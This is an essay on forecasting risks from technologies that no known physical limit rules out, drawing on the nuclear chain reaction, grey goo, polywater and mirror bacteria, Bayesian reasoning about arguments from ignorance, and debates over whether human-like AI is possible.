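By 1933 physicists knew that atomic nuclei hold far more energy than chemical bonds. They could release a little of it by firing particles at a target, but most missed the nuclei, so the experiments consumed much more energy than they produced. On 11 September that year Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, told the British Association that hopes of getting power this way were "moonshine".

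Accounts differ on how sweeping Rutherford's forecast was. One newspaper reported that he spoke only of "the means at present at our disposal". According to his biographer, quoted in the notes to the physicist Leo Szilard's recollections, *England 1933*, he added that scientists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercial scale. He also reminded the audience that Lord Kelvin had declared the atom indestructible in the same city in 1907. Rutherford's own forecast was a judgement about the experiments of the day, and he offered no argument covering every possible nuclear reaction.

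Szilard read about the speech in London and thought of a reaction it had left out. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could keep a reaction going by itself. Two neutrons would lead to four, then eight, and after 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

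Nobody knew of such an element. Szilard suspected beryllium because, going by its published mass, it could break up and release a neutron, but the calculation relied on a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He wanted £2,000 to have someone test all 92 elements, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried but failed to raise the money. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard he would have no luck in England with such fantastic ideas. In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. A colleague who read the patent then would have had good reason to set it aside, because it named no fuel that would work and parts of it relied on heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had shown to exist.

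The missing element proved to be uranium, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found in December 1938 could be split by neutrons. Experts were still doubtful about a chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of AI, retells how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi for his opinion. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when Rabi pressed him, put it at 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote.

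The first bomb test, Trinity, came less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech and six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Szilard's idea alone had produced nothing in its first five years. Rapid progress came after fission was discovered, and it took a wartime project that cost more than $20 billion in today's money.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler proposed the *molecular assembler*, a microscopic machine that would build objects by placing reactive molecules in exact positions. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build copies of itself. Drexler warned that copies able to feed on living things might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as grey goo.

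In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that assemblers were physically impossible. An assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which Drexler and Smalley argue about this.

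Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. The atoms in a molecule stay attached to their neighbours, so a machine only has to position the whole molecule, and the enzymes in living cells work without fingers too. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon, and that doing the same job without water would take a chemistry nobody knew. Drexler said he meant instead a tiny factory with conveyors and mechanical arms, which would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that getting the right one takes something very much like an enzyme.

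Smalley ended by treating Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as implicit agreement that the idea could not work. That doesn't follow, because a missing design shows only that nobody yet knows how to build the machine. Drexler's assurance that his analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny is no better evidence that somebody could build it. Smalley's argument also doesn't rule out the feared outcome, because it covers only particular mechanisms and the fear was of any machine that copies itself in the wild. Bacteria already do that in water, though the argument has more force against the dry, diamond-like machines that Drexler wanted. But by 2003 Drexler was describing factories that contained no roaming replicators, so much of the exchange was not about grey goo.

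*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) instead examines how fast such machines could spread if someone did build them. Copying speed alone hardly limits them. If one replicator of 70 million atoms and all its copies each reproduced in about 100 seconds, they would use up the carbon in all living things in just over two hours. Wind would need about a month to carry the machines around the world from a single point, but releasing them at 10,000 places could cut that to about six hours.

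Heat is a stronger limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of these machines would give off about 100 million joules, and the calculation then goes as follows:

1. All living things together have a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting them would release about 5 × 10²³ joules.
2. A warmer Earth radiates more heat into space. If its surface warmed by 4°C, it would lose about 10¹⁶ extra joules per second.
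3. Getting rid of the heat at that rate would take 5 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

The machines could finish in less than twenty months. Freitas chose 4°C because climate scientists could immediately detect warming of about that size. Machines that tolerated more heat could work faster, and at the boiling point of water the same calculation gives about twelve days. Drexler had suggested that very efficient machines might give off a thousand times less heat, which would shorten all these times a thousandfold, but Freitas knew of no design that could do it. The calculation therefore shows that faster machines would be harder to conceal, and Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would detect an outbreak early. It does not estimate how likely anyone is to build the machines, although Freitas thought them highly unlikely to arise by accident.

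Nobody has built a self-replicating assembler in the forty years since *Engines of Creation*, and it is hard to tell why. Smalley would have attributed this to chemistry. Drexler complained that the belief that assemblers were infeasible had held back American work, and said that building them would take a large coordinated effort. If nobody has made that effort, the lack of an assembler is only weak evidence that such an effort would fail.

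### Polywater

People feared polywater, a substance that some of the world's best laboratories believed they had already made. In the early 1960s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin condensed water vapour in hair-thin glass tubes and found a liquid denser than water. Boris Deryagin, who directed a leading institute in Moscow, took over the work. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), his team reported that the liquid froze at −40°C and boiled at around 200°C, and he came to believe that it was the most stable form of water. In June 1969 a group led by the American chemist Ellis Lippincott published a spectrum of the liquid that matched no known substance. They proposed that the water molecules had linked into a polymer, and named the liquid polywater.

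If polywater was more stable than ordinary water, a drop might convert any water it touched. In October 1969 the physicist Frank Donahoe warned in *Nature* that it was "the most dangerous material on earth" and that laboratories should treat it like a deadly virus until someone had shown it to be safe. Time's *Unnatural Water* reported his fear that polywater could leave the Earth resembling Venus. Lippincott considered the danger slight but agreed that researchers should handle it with care.

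Sceptics pointed out that water has been in contact with silica, the main ingredient of glass and sand, for millions of years. Polywater was supposed to form where the two met. If it did, and if it then spread, no ordinary water should be left. *Polywater*, a Canadian government review (Manning, Adams and colleagues, 1972), attributes this argument to the chemist Joel Hildebrand.

As with cosmic rays and colliders, this argument works only if natural conditions match those in the laboratory. Deryagin used freshly drawn tubes, and a defender could have said that nature has nothing like them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, makes a broader objection. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance would produce only a minute fraction of them, but a person who understood water well could go straight to a dangerous one. This objection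 is strong for a carefully designed substance but much weaker for polywater, which supposedly formed by itself when vapour condensed in a narrow space.

The question of whether polywater would spread became moot when chemists found that the liquid was not a new form of water. Manning and colleagues made some and concluded that it was mainly a solution of silicic acid, formed from dissolved glass. Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs found that sweat wrung from his shirt after a handball game had a spectrum that matched polywater's. A later history from London South Bank University describes the sweat explanation as unlikely for the original experiments and notes that some samples contained only silica. It also counts more than 500 papers on the subject between 1962 and 1974. In 1973, four years after Donahoe's warning, Deryagin accepted that impurities explained the results, as *Anomalous water* in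 Physics Today reported that year.

The first of the three probabilities in a forecast of disaster was zero. Donahoe had reasoned sensibly about what polywater would do if it was what its discoverers claimed. But a forecaster in 1969 also needed to estimate the probability that the discoverers were wrong, and had good reason to set it high, because the samples were too small for a proper chemical analysis.

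### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" units. A *mirror bacterium* would have the opposite form of every such molecule. It would function just as the ordinary version does if it had food it could use, so it is chemically possible in principle.

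In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one. The group behind the paper, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, included researchers who had held making mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Their reasons for changing their minds form a chain:

- Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display, and do not reliably trigger antibodies.
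- Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying.
- Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them, so they could persist in soil and water.
- Some common bacteria can live entirely on nutrients that have no handedness, and mirror versions of them could do the same.

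Each step is uncertain. Mirror bacteria would be worse at using nutrients that have a handedness, including ordinary glucose, which could prevent them from competing in many places. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and give no probability, but they say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

Hildebrand's answer to polywater doesn't work for mirror bacteria. Evolution changes organisms in small steps, and no series of small steps could reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. We should therefore expect mirror bacteria to be absent from nature whether or not they would be dangerous.

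Chemists can already make large working mirror proteins and mirror strands of DNA or RNA a thousand units long, and other groups are trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. If those groups succeed, someone could repeat their work with mirror parts to make a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues thought a mirror cell was probably at least a decade away. Two of them later estimated 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health.

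The paper recommends that governments forbid research aimed at making mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. It also recommends preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, but would leave work on individual mirror molecules unrestricted because they may be useful as drugs. The group considers built-in safeguards inadequate because a bacterium engineered to need a laboratory nutrient could evolve to live without it, or another laboratory could deliberately remove the need. After the warning, the group planned meetings in Britain, Singapore and elsewhere for other scientists to scrutinise the findings and discuss prevention. As of December 2026 nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but the forecast implied that nobody would have done so by then, with or without these measures.

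### The limited lesson

| Case | What theory said | What people feared | What experts expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | Possible if a suitable element existed | Bombs that destroy cities | Rutherford: moonshine; Fermi, after fission: 10% | First bomb 12 years after Szilard's idea |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | No agreed obstacle; heat limits their speed | Machines that consume all living things | Drexler: feasible; Smalley: impossible | Nobody has built one in 40 years |
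| Polywater | No settled account of its structure | Conversion of the oceans | Divided; Lippincott thought the danger slight | The substance did not exist |
| Mirror bacteria | Possible in principle | Lethal infections in many species | At least a decade away | Still undecided |

Some technologies that physics allowed arrived quickly, some took a long time, and some have not arrived. Knowing only that no theory forbids a technology is therefore not enough to predict which will happen. Experts' confidence was not much help either. Rutherford and Smalley each dismissed an idea, and only Rutherford has clearly been proved wrong.

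### Why famous cases cannot supply a base rate

These four cases are too few to give a reliable base rate. One of the four technologies arrived and did the harm that people feared, which gives a rate of 1 in 4. The rate rises to 1 in 3 if we leave out mirror bacteria, because it is too early to know their outcome, and to 1 in 2 if we also leave out nanomachines, because they might still arrive. A larger collection would make the rate less sensitive to such choices, but the selection would still be skewed, since people remember cases partly because of how they ended.

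Suppose that over a century people seriously feared 200 technologies whose risks no physical theory bounded, and that 10 of them led to disaster. Historians write about nine of the ten disasters and nine or ten of the other 190 cases. A forecaster who reads the histories finds about 18 cases, roughly half of them disasters, although the true rate is 5%. Reading more histories doesn't help, because all of them omit the same forgotten fears. The sample has *selection bias* because the outcome affects whether a case gets into it.

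The forecaster could correct the figure by estimating how much more likely people are to remember a disaster than a harmless case, but this requires knowing how many harmless cases have been forgotten. Szilard's story illustrates this selective memory. He knew what an atomic bomb would mean because he had read *The World Set Free*, a novel H. G. Wells wrote in 1913 about a war fought with atomic bombs. People still mention the novel because such bombs were later built, but nobody keeps a count of novels about weapons that never were.

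People who are making a case also select examples that support it. In his open letter to Smalley, Drexler compared his studies of assemblers to work on spaceflight before Sputnik and to calculations of chain reactions before the Manhattan Project, both of which succeeded. He could also have compared them to the structures that chemists proposed for polywater, a substance that turned out not to exist. A sceptic can do the same by listing only scares that came to nothing. Some forecasters use lists of successful research programmes to estimate when AI will arrive, and these lists have the same problem.

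An unbiased list would need a rule for admitting cases that does not depend on how they ended. The rule might admit every warning in a fixed set of journals between 1900 and 1980 that an unbuilt technology could kill a million people, provided nobody had published a bound when the warning appeared. The compiler would have to search the journals themselves, since later historians have already selected which warnings to mention. That search would still miss work that was secret at the time, such as Szilard's patent, which the British government did not publish until 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

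The compiler would also have to decide in advance what counts as the outcome and from what date to count. The atomic bomb came 32 years after Wells's novel, 12 after Szilard's idea and six and a half after the discovery of fission. Cases that are still open, such as mirror bacteria, should stay on the list with the number of years elapsed so far, because dropping them or counting them as harmless would distort the rate. The list should also record what people did about each warning. If nobody ever makes a mirror bacterium, it may be because the warning worked, and the case would then be weak evidence of what happens when people ignore a warning.

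### Dangers that nobody had thought of

Even a perfect list of warnings would contain only dangers somebody had imagined. Nielsen's notes discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and governing itself. Nielsen does not decide whether this is true, but argues that people cannot judge it by looking for dangers they can already describe.

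Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin layer of oxide. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary ones. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and take its oxygen, so an inhabitant who produced a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread from grain to grain across the planet. The inhabitants would have thought this absurd until they understood the chemistry, after which any of them could do it. Nielsen has only roughly checked whether such a fire would spread, and one invented planet is no evidence of how common such dangers are.

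Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nothing in his experience suggested that bringing two inert lumps of metal together could destroy a city. In 1900 nobody could have put nuclear fission on a list of risks, because nobody yet knew that atoms had nuclei. Even a careful base rate from past warnings would therefore apply only to dangers that people have already described, such as mirror bacteria, and not to the total risk from future discoveries, some of which will make possible things that nobody has yet thought to fear.

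## Turning "no known limit" into a probability

When nobody can bound a risk, people tend to draw whichever conclusion suits them. Someone excited or frightened by a technology concludes that it is possible because nothing in physics forbids it, while a sceptic concludes that it is impossible because nobody has shown that it can be done. Both are using the *argument from ignorance*, which treats a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false, or as false because nobody has shown it to be true. Philosophers since John Locke have called this a fallacy, but scientists reason this way every day and are often right to.

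### When a failed search is evidence

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. Hardly anyone accepts the first, but doctors rely on arguments like the second whenever they prescribe a drug.

In *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995), the philosopher Douglas Walton defends many everyday uses of the argument from ignorance and criticises others, including some from the Salem witchcraft trials. In earlier work he used the example of a railway timetable. If the entry for the one o'clock train from London to Newcastle doesn't mention Hatfield, a passenger can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. Walton called this property *epistemic closure*, meaning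 that the record is complete and anything missing from it can be treated as false.

Few records are as complete as a timetable, so it helps to treat arguments from ignorance as stronger or weaker. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, treat the textbook examples as weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extend this to other supposed fallacies and find that their strength depends on their content. Suppose you ask the organiser of an office picnic whether a colleague is coming, and learn that he hasn't declined. This is almost worthless as evidence if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everybody has, he is coming. Between those extremes, your confidence should rise with the share of people who have replied.

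"No known limit, so it's possible" uses the lack of a disproof to support a positive claim, as the arguments about the ghosts and the picnic do. Some philosophers might suspect that this form is always fallacious, even if the drug argument is not. Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reject it by asking 72 students to rate arguments about trains, library books, hospital notes and a secret treaty. The students gave this form an average of 3.4, where 10 meant totally convinced. In the library case, they found it more convincing than the more familiar argument that a book isn't there because the catalogue doesn't list it. These ratings show only what students find persuasive. Bayes' theorem provides the reason for accepting such arguments and a measure of their strength.

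### The rule

Suppose that a technology is either possible or ruled out by a real limit, such as a law of physics. Let *d* be the probability that, if there is a real limit, somebody would have found it by now. The likelihood ratio then follows in three steps:

1. If the technology is possible, there is no limit to find, so the probability that nobody has found one is 1.
2. If a limit exists, the probability that nobody has found it is 1 − *d*.
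3. Finding no limit is therefore 1/(1 − *d*) times as probable if the technology is possible as it is if a limit exists.

Putting this into the odds form of Bayes' theorem gives:

odds that it is possible, after the search = odds before the search × 1/(1 − *d*)

To see the rule at work, imagine 100 proposed technologies, of which 50 are possible and 50 are not. If *d* is 0.9, researchers will have found the limit for 45 of the impossible ones. That leaves 55 with no known limit, and 50 of those are possible, or 91%. The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

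| Probability before the search | *d* | Odds multiplied by | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 10 | 91% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 5% | 0.9 | 10 | 34% |

All three rows describe a technology with no known limit. In the second row, hardly anyone has looked for a limit, or nobody knew how to look, so the probability that the technology is possible barely changes. In the third, a thorough search multiplies the odds by ten, but the technology is still more likely to be impossible than possible. An argument from ignorance goes wrong when somebody jumps to near-certainty without considering the prior odds or how much the search should change them.

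The first step assumes that experts never claim a limit that doesn't exist. Smalley may have done that with molecular assemblers. If *f* is the probability that experts would have declared a possible technology impossible, the multiplier becomes (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). With *d* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.2, it falls from 10 to 8. If *f* equals *d*, the multiplier is 1, because experts who reject possible and impossible technologies at the same rate provide no information about which is which.

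The forecaster also has to set the prior without using the result of the search. Someone who starts at 80% because "physicists would have noticed a problem" has already counted the fact that physicists haven't reported one, and should not update on it again.

### Estimating the chance that someone would have found a limit

In 1890 an engineer could have correctly said that no accepted theory prevented a vehicle from travelling faster than light. The limit existed, but special relativity, which implies it, wasn't published until 1905. So *d* was close to zero, and the lack of a known limit was very weak evidence that there was none. *d* is high only when a theory covers the case and people have used it to look for an obstacle.

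Mirror bacteria come closer to meeting that condition. The chemistry that governs them is well understood, and some of the scientists who assessed them had hoped to make them, so they had a reason to look for obstacles. For polywater in 1969, *d* was much lower, because nobody had a settled theory of the liquid or enough of it to analyse.

More searches raise *d* only if they could have found limits that earlier searches would have missed. Suppose two research groups each had a 50% chance of finding a limit if one existed. If they worked independently, the chance that both would miss it is 25%, so finding nothing quadruples the odds that the technology is possible. If the second group only repeated the first group's calculation, finding nothing doubles the odds, however many more groups repeat it.

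Estimating *d* from how long people took to discover the known limits would overestimate it. That history leaves out every limit that nobody has discovered yet, and those take the longest to discover. Lists of famous inventions have the same selection bias.

### From possible to dangerous

The rule gives only the first of the three probabilities in a forecast of disaster, the probability that the technology can exist. In the earlier example, a forecaster who put it at 90% ended with a 4.5% chance of disaster. Certainty that the technology was possible would raise that only to 5%. Once a forecaster is fairly sure that a technology can exist, further argument about limits will barely change the forecast, so the effort should go into the other two probabilities.

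People who defend a technology make the matching mistake about the third factor when they say that nobody has proved it dangerous. Let *s* be the probability that testing would have revealed a danger if there were one. By the same reasoning, a clean result multiplies the odds that the technology is safe by 1/(1 − *s*). Suppose a drug trial with 3,000 patients finds no serious reactions. If the drug harmed 1 patient in 1,000, the trial would have had a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one case, so the clean result multiplies the odds against a danger of that size by 20. If the drug harmed 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been only 3%, and the clean result multiplies the odds by 1.03.

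A machine that nobody has built has never been tested. Theory or weaker versions of the machine can still provide some evidence, but *s* is usually small, so "nobody has proved it dangerous" is weak evidence that the machine is safe. "Nobody has proved it safe" is no better as evidence of danger. It counts only to the extent that somebody could have proved the machine safe if it were, and nobody could do that for most technologies, including ordinary ones such as ladders.

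### Achievable with the right knowledge

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argued that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. If so, all this caution seems unnecessary. He reasoned that if some physical change could never happen, whatever people knew, that would be a regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, and the explanation would be a law of nature or follow from one, so the laws of nature would forbid the change.

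Even if Deutsch is right, the principle is about the true laws of nature, including undiscovered ones, while a forecaster knows only that present theories contain no prohibition. Getting from present theories to the true laws takes an estimate of *d*, so the principle doesn't replace the rule. It also doesn't determine when a technology will arrive, since the right knowledge may take ten years or ten thousand to acquire. A technology that arrives in ten thousand years adds nothing to the risk this century. The principle covers defences too. If a self-replicating machine is achievable with the right knowledge, a means of stopping it is presumably achievable as well, and the principle doesn't imply which will come first.

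In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defines a *mere possibility argument* as one that draws a conclusion about what to do solely from the fact that an action could have some consequence. His main examples come from nanotechnology, which critics wanted to stop because it might produce mind control and enthusiasts wanted to fund because it might clear blocked arteries. The problem is that anyone can produce an unlimited number of such arguments, since almost any action could, for example, start a quarrel that ends in a war.

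Hansson doesn't reject them all. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. He should listen to a warning that it might be loaded, even though nobody has any reason to think it is. Pulling the trigger has no benefit that could compete with the danger. In most cases something does compete, and Hansson proposes two tests:

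- **Alternative effects.** Is an opposite effect at least as plausible? Insect-sized flying robots might be used to attack people, but they might also provide intelligence that makes war less likely.
- **Alternative causes.** Is the effect just as plausible without the technology? Critics warned that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but most useful new technologies might do that, so it isn't a reason to single out nanotechnology.

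The tests show why "no known limit" is a weak basis for a decision. No known limit stops advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, and none stops it from preventing one. To judge either outcome more likely, a person has to describe how it would happen and give some evidence for the steps. Ord and colleagues relied on a similar requirement to distinguish colliders from falling pencils.

Hansson goes further, arguing that too little is known about the possible dangers of future nanotechnology to make any meaningful estimate of their probability. That seems too strong as a general rule. Someone deciding whether to fund a technology acts as if the danger had some rough probability, and it is better to state that probability where others can criticise it. But his warning fully applies to any estimate based only on the lack of a known limit.

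### The human brain as an existence proof

Forecasters have much better evidence that general intelligence is physically possible than the lack of a known limit. The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and can learn to do almost any cognitive task that people do. Its existence rules out any law of nature that would prevent matter from being generally intelligent, however poorly anyone has searched for such a law. Szilard had no comparable evidence for the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

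Two narrower kinds of limit could still exist. Something in the brain's biology might do something that no program can do. Or a program that could do it might exist but be too hard for anyone to find.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, makes an argument that bears on the second. Computer scientists call a problem *intractable* if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could handle large cases. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them is an intractable problem, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are intractable. Their belief rests on the unproven conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Guerzhoy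 would rather doubt the conjecture than accept that such an unlikely event happened, though doubting that the problem is intractable is simpler still.

The selection effect that weakened the argument from the Earth's survival also makes it harder to rule out that human intelligence was a fluke. Anyone who asks how often evolution produces intelligence lives on a planet where it did, however rare that is. Human evolution is therefore weak evidence that a blind search finds such designs easily, but it is still excellent evidence that they are possible, since no selection effect can make an impossible object appear. Engineers also have an advantage over evolution, because they can study finished brains and what people have written and said.

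The existence proof is weaker for systems further above human level. A machine that matched one person could, with enough hardware, run faster than a person or in thousands of copies. The result would resemble a large, well-coordinated organisation, which is only a modest step beyond the evidence because large organisations exist. But no brain is an example of a system that could work out things no human organisation ever could.

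There are reasons to think such a system is possible. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on scarce food, and nerves carry signals at around 100 metres per second, while electronic signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. It would be a strange coincidence if the best intelligence that physics allows also satisfied those constraints. But this argument only concerns the constraints, and whether removing them would help depends on whether ability keeps increasing with size and speed. People could learn from birds that heavy objects can fly, but not whether supersonic flight was possible, which aircraft eventually achieved by methods that no bird uses.

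### Physical limits on computation

Physics limits what any computer can do, but the limit probably leaves room for AI far faster than the brain. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A machine that ran on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase up to about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Estimates of how much computing the brain does vary widely, but 10¹⁵ operations per second is a common middle value. If each operation erased one bit, a machine could run several million times faster than the brain on the same power before reaching the limit.

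The more basic limits are even looser. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that quantum mechanics allows one kilogram of matter to perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. That is more than 10³⁵ times the middle estimate for the brain, and a machine would need to convert its entire mass to energy to reach it. This limit is too high to rule out anything that people fear.

Even a tight limit on operations would be hard to use, because nobody has a theory that connects operations per second to what a system can accomplish. Freitas could turn a limit on heat into a minimum time for machines to consume all living things, because he could calculate the energy needed to convert a kilogram of matter. But nobody can calculate how many operations it takes to deceive a government or design a virus.

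Mathematics supplies limits of other kinds. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists several dozen proposed ones, covering learning, prediction, optimisation and other topics. The results listed under "uncontainability" and "unpredictability of superhuman AI" restrict what people can do about a powerful AI system, not how powerful it can be. If they held, they would tend to raise the third probability in a forecast of disaster, whereas a useful bound has to lower one of the three.

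### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

Two groups have tried to supply a limit that would lower such a probability. The first, a team of cognitive and computer scientists (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), set out to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that nobody can build a human-like AI by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has better conditions than any real engineer. She can collect as many error-free samples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented.

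Her task also sounds easy. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and she only has to succeed some of the time. The proof that she can't do this quickly runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method could always do Dr. Ingenia's task.
2. Take a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver gets a source of paired data and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts the second item of each pair perfectly from the first, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which.
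3. The fast method would solve this problem too. Run it on the data several times and test the resulting programs on new samples. If the best one clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists, and if not, none does.
4. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved, in 2022, that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The fast method therefore cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will at best be "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a suitable program exists, but argue about whether anyone could find that program. If the argument is sound, it would lower the second of the three probabilities but not the first.

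*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the error in the third step. The data in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, so the step works only for a method that can learn from all such sources. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on one source, human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, human chess moves almost always follow the rules. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but it does not show that human behaviour is too hard to learn.

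Every line of the proof still works if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to label those photographs well, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Guerzhoy considers two ways to repair the proof. One is to stress that it covers only data sources that a computer can sample efficiently. But those include the scrambled output of cryptographic functions, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything like it. The other is to point out that a person with pen and paper can follow any procedure, however complicated, so human behaviour must include some unlearnable parts. But learning becomes easier if the samples include what the person writes down along the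 way, and if they leave it out, the task becomes artificial, like predicting encrypted messages without the key.

Any successful proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done. It would also have to allow for *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning system to pick up some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to images, and nobody knows whether a design suited to human thought exists. Guerzhoy shows that the theorem provides no bound, but doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn to think as people do, so that question remains open.

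Even a sound version would have left a gap, because a system could be dangerous without resembling a person. Transformative AI, as Karnofsky defined it, has to change the world but need not behave like a human.

### The claim that nobody can model intelligence

The philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author, Jobst Landgrebe, make a more sweeping claim. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) reports that they think it impossible to engineer a machine with the cognitive abilities of a crow. They accept that machines can beat people in closed settings with fixed rules, but they think machines cannot cope with an open world.

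In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument and answer their critics. A computer can only run a mathematical model, and they hold that nobody can construct an adequate model of the human mind, because the mind is a *complex system* whose behaviour is *non-ergodic*. In a non-ergodic process, what happens to one case over time can differ from the average across many cases. Their argument doesn't rely on a shortage of computing power.

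They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5% per round. But a typical player wins about as often as he loses, and a win and a loss together multiply his money by 0.9. He therefore loses about 5% per round and eventually loses almost everything, so the average over all players is a poor predictor of his results.

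Machine learning relies on the assumption that a system will meet situations drawn from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations from outside that distribution, so no training set can be adequate, and good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance afterwards. They conclude that AGI will never be possible.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) replies to Landgrebe and Smith's book that its claims are often about "existing" mathematics or "any known type" of model. At most, these claims show that nobody can build AGI with today's methods. To conclude that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith also need the premise that no other methods exist, which they don't prove. This is an argument from ignorance, with the same weakness as Smalley's inference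 from Drexler's missing design. It has some force if mathematicians would probably have found a suitable method by now if one existed, but nobody has shown that they would.

Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs a perfect model. People drive without predicting traffic exactly, and a self-driving car needs only to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. A machine also does not have to copy how the brain works, since it could produce similar results by other means.

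Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper doesn't remove these difficulties. They argue well against one defence of AGI, which starts from Deutsch's older principle that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Simulating a brain this way would require knowing the exact state of about 10²⁶ particles and everything that affects them, which nobody will ever measure. But AI developers aren't trying to simulate particles, so this argument doesn't apply to most of the field.

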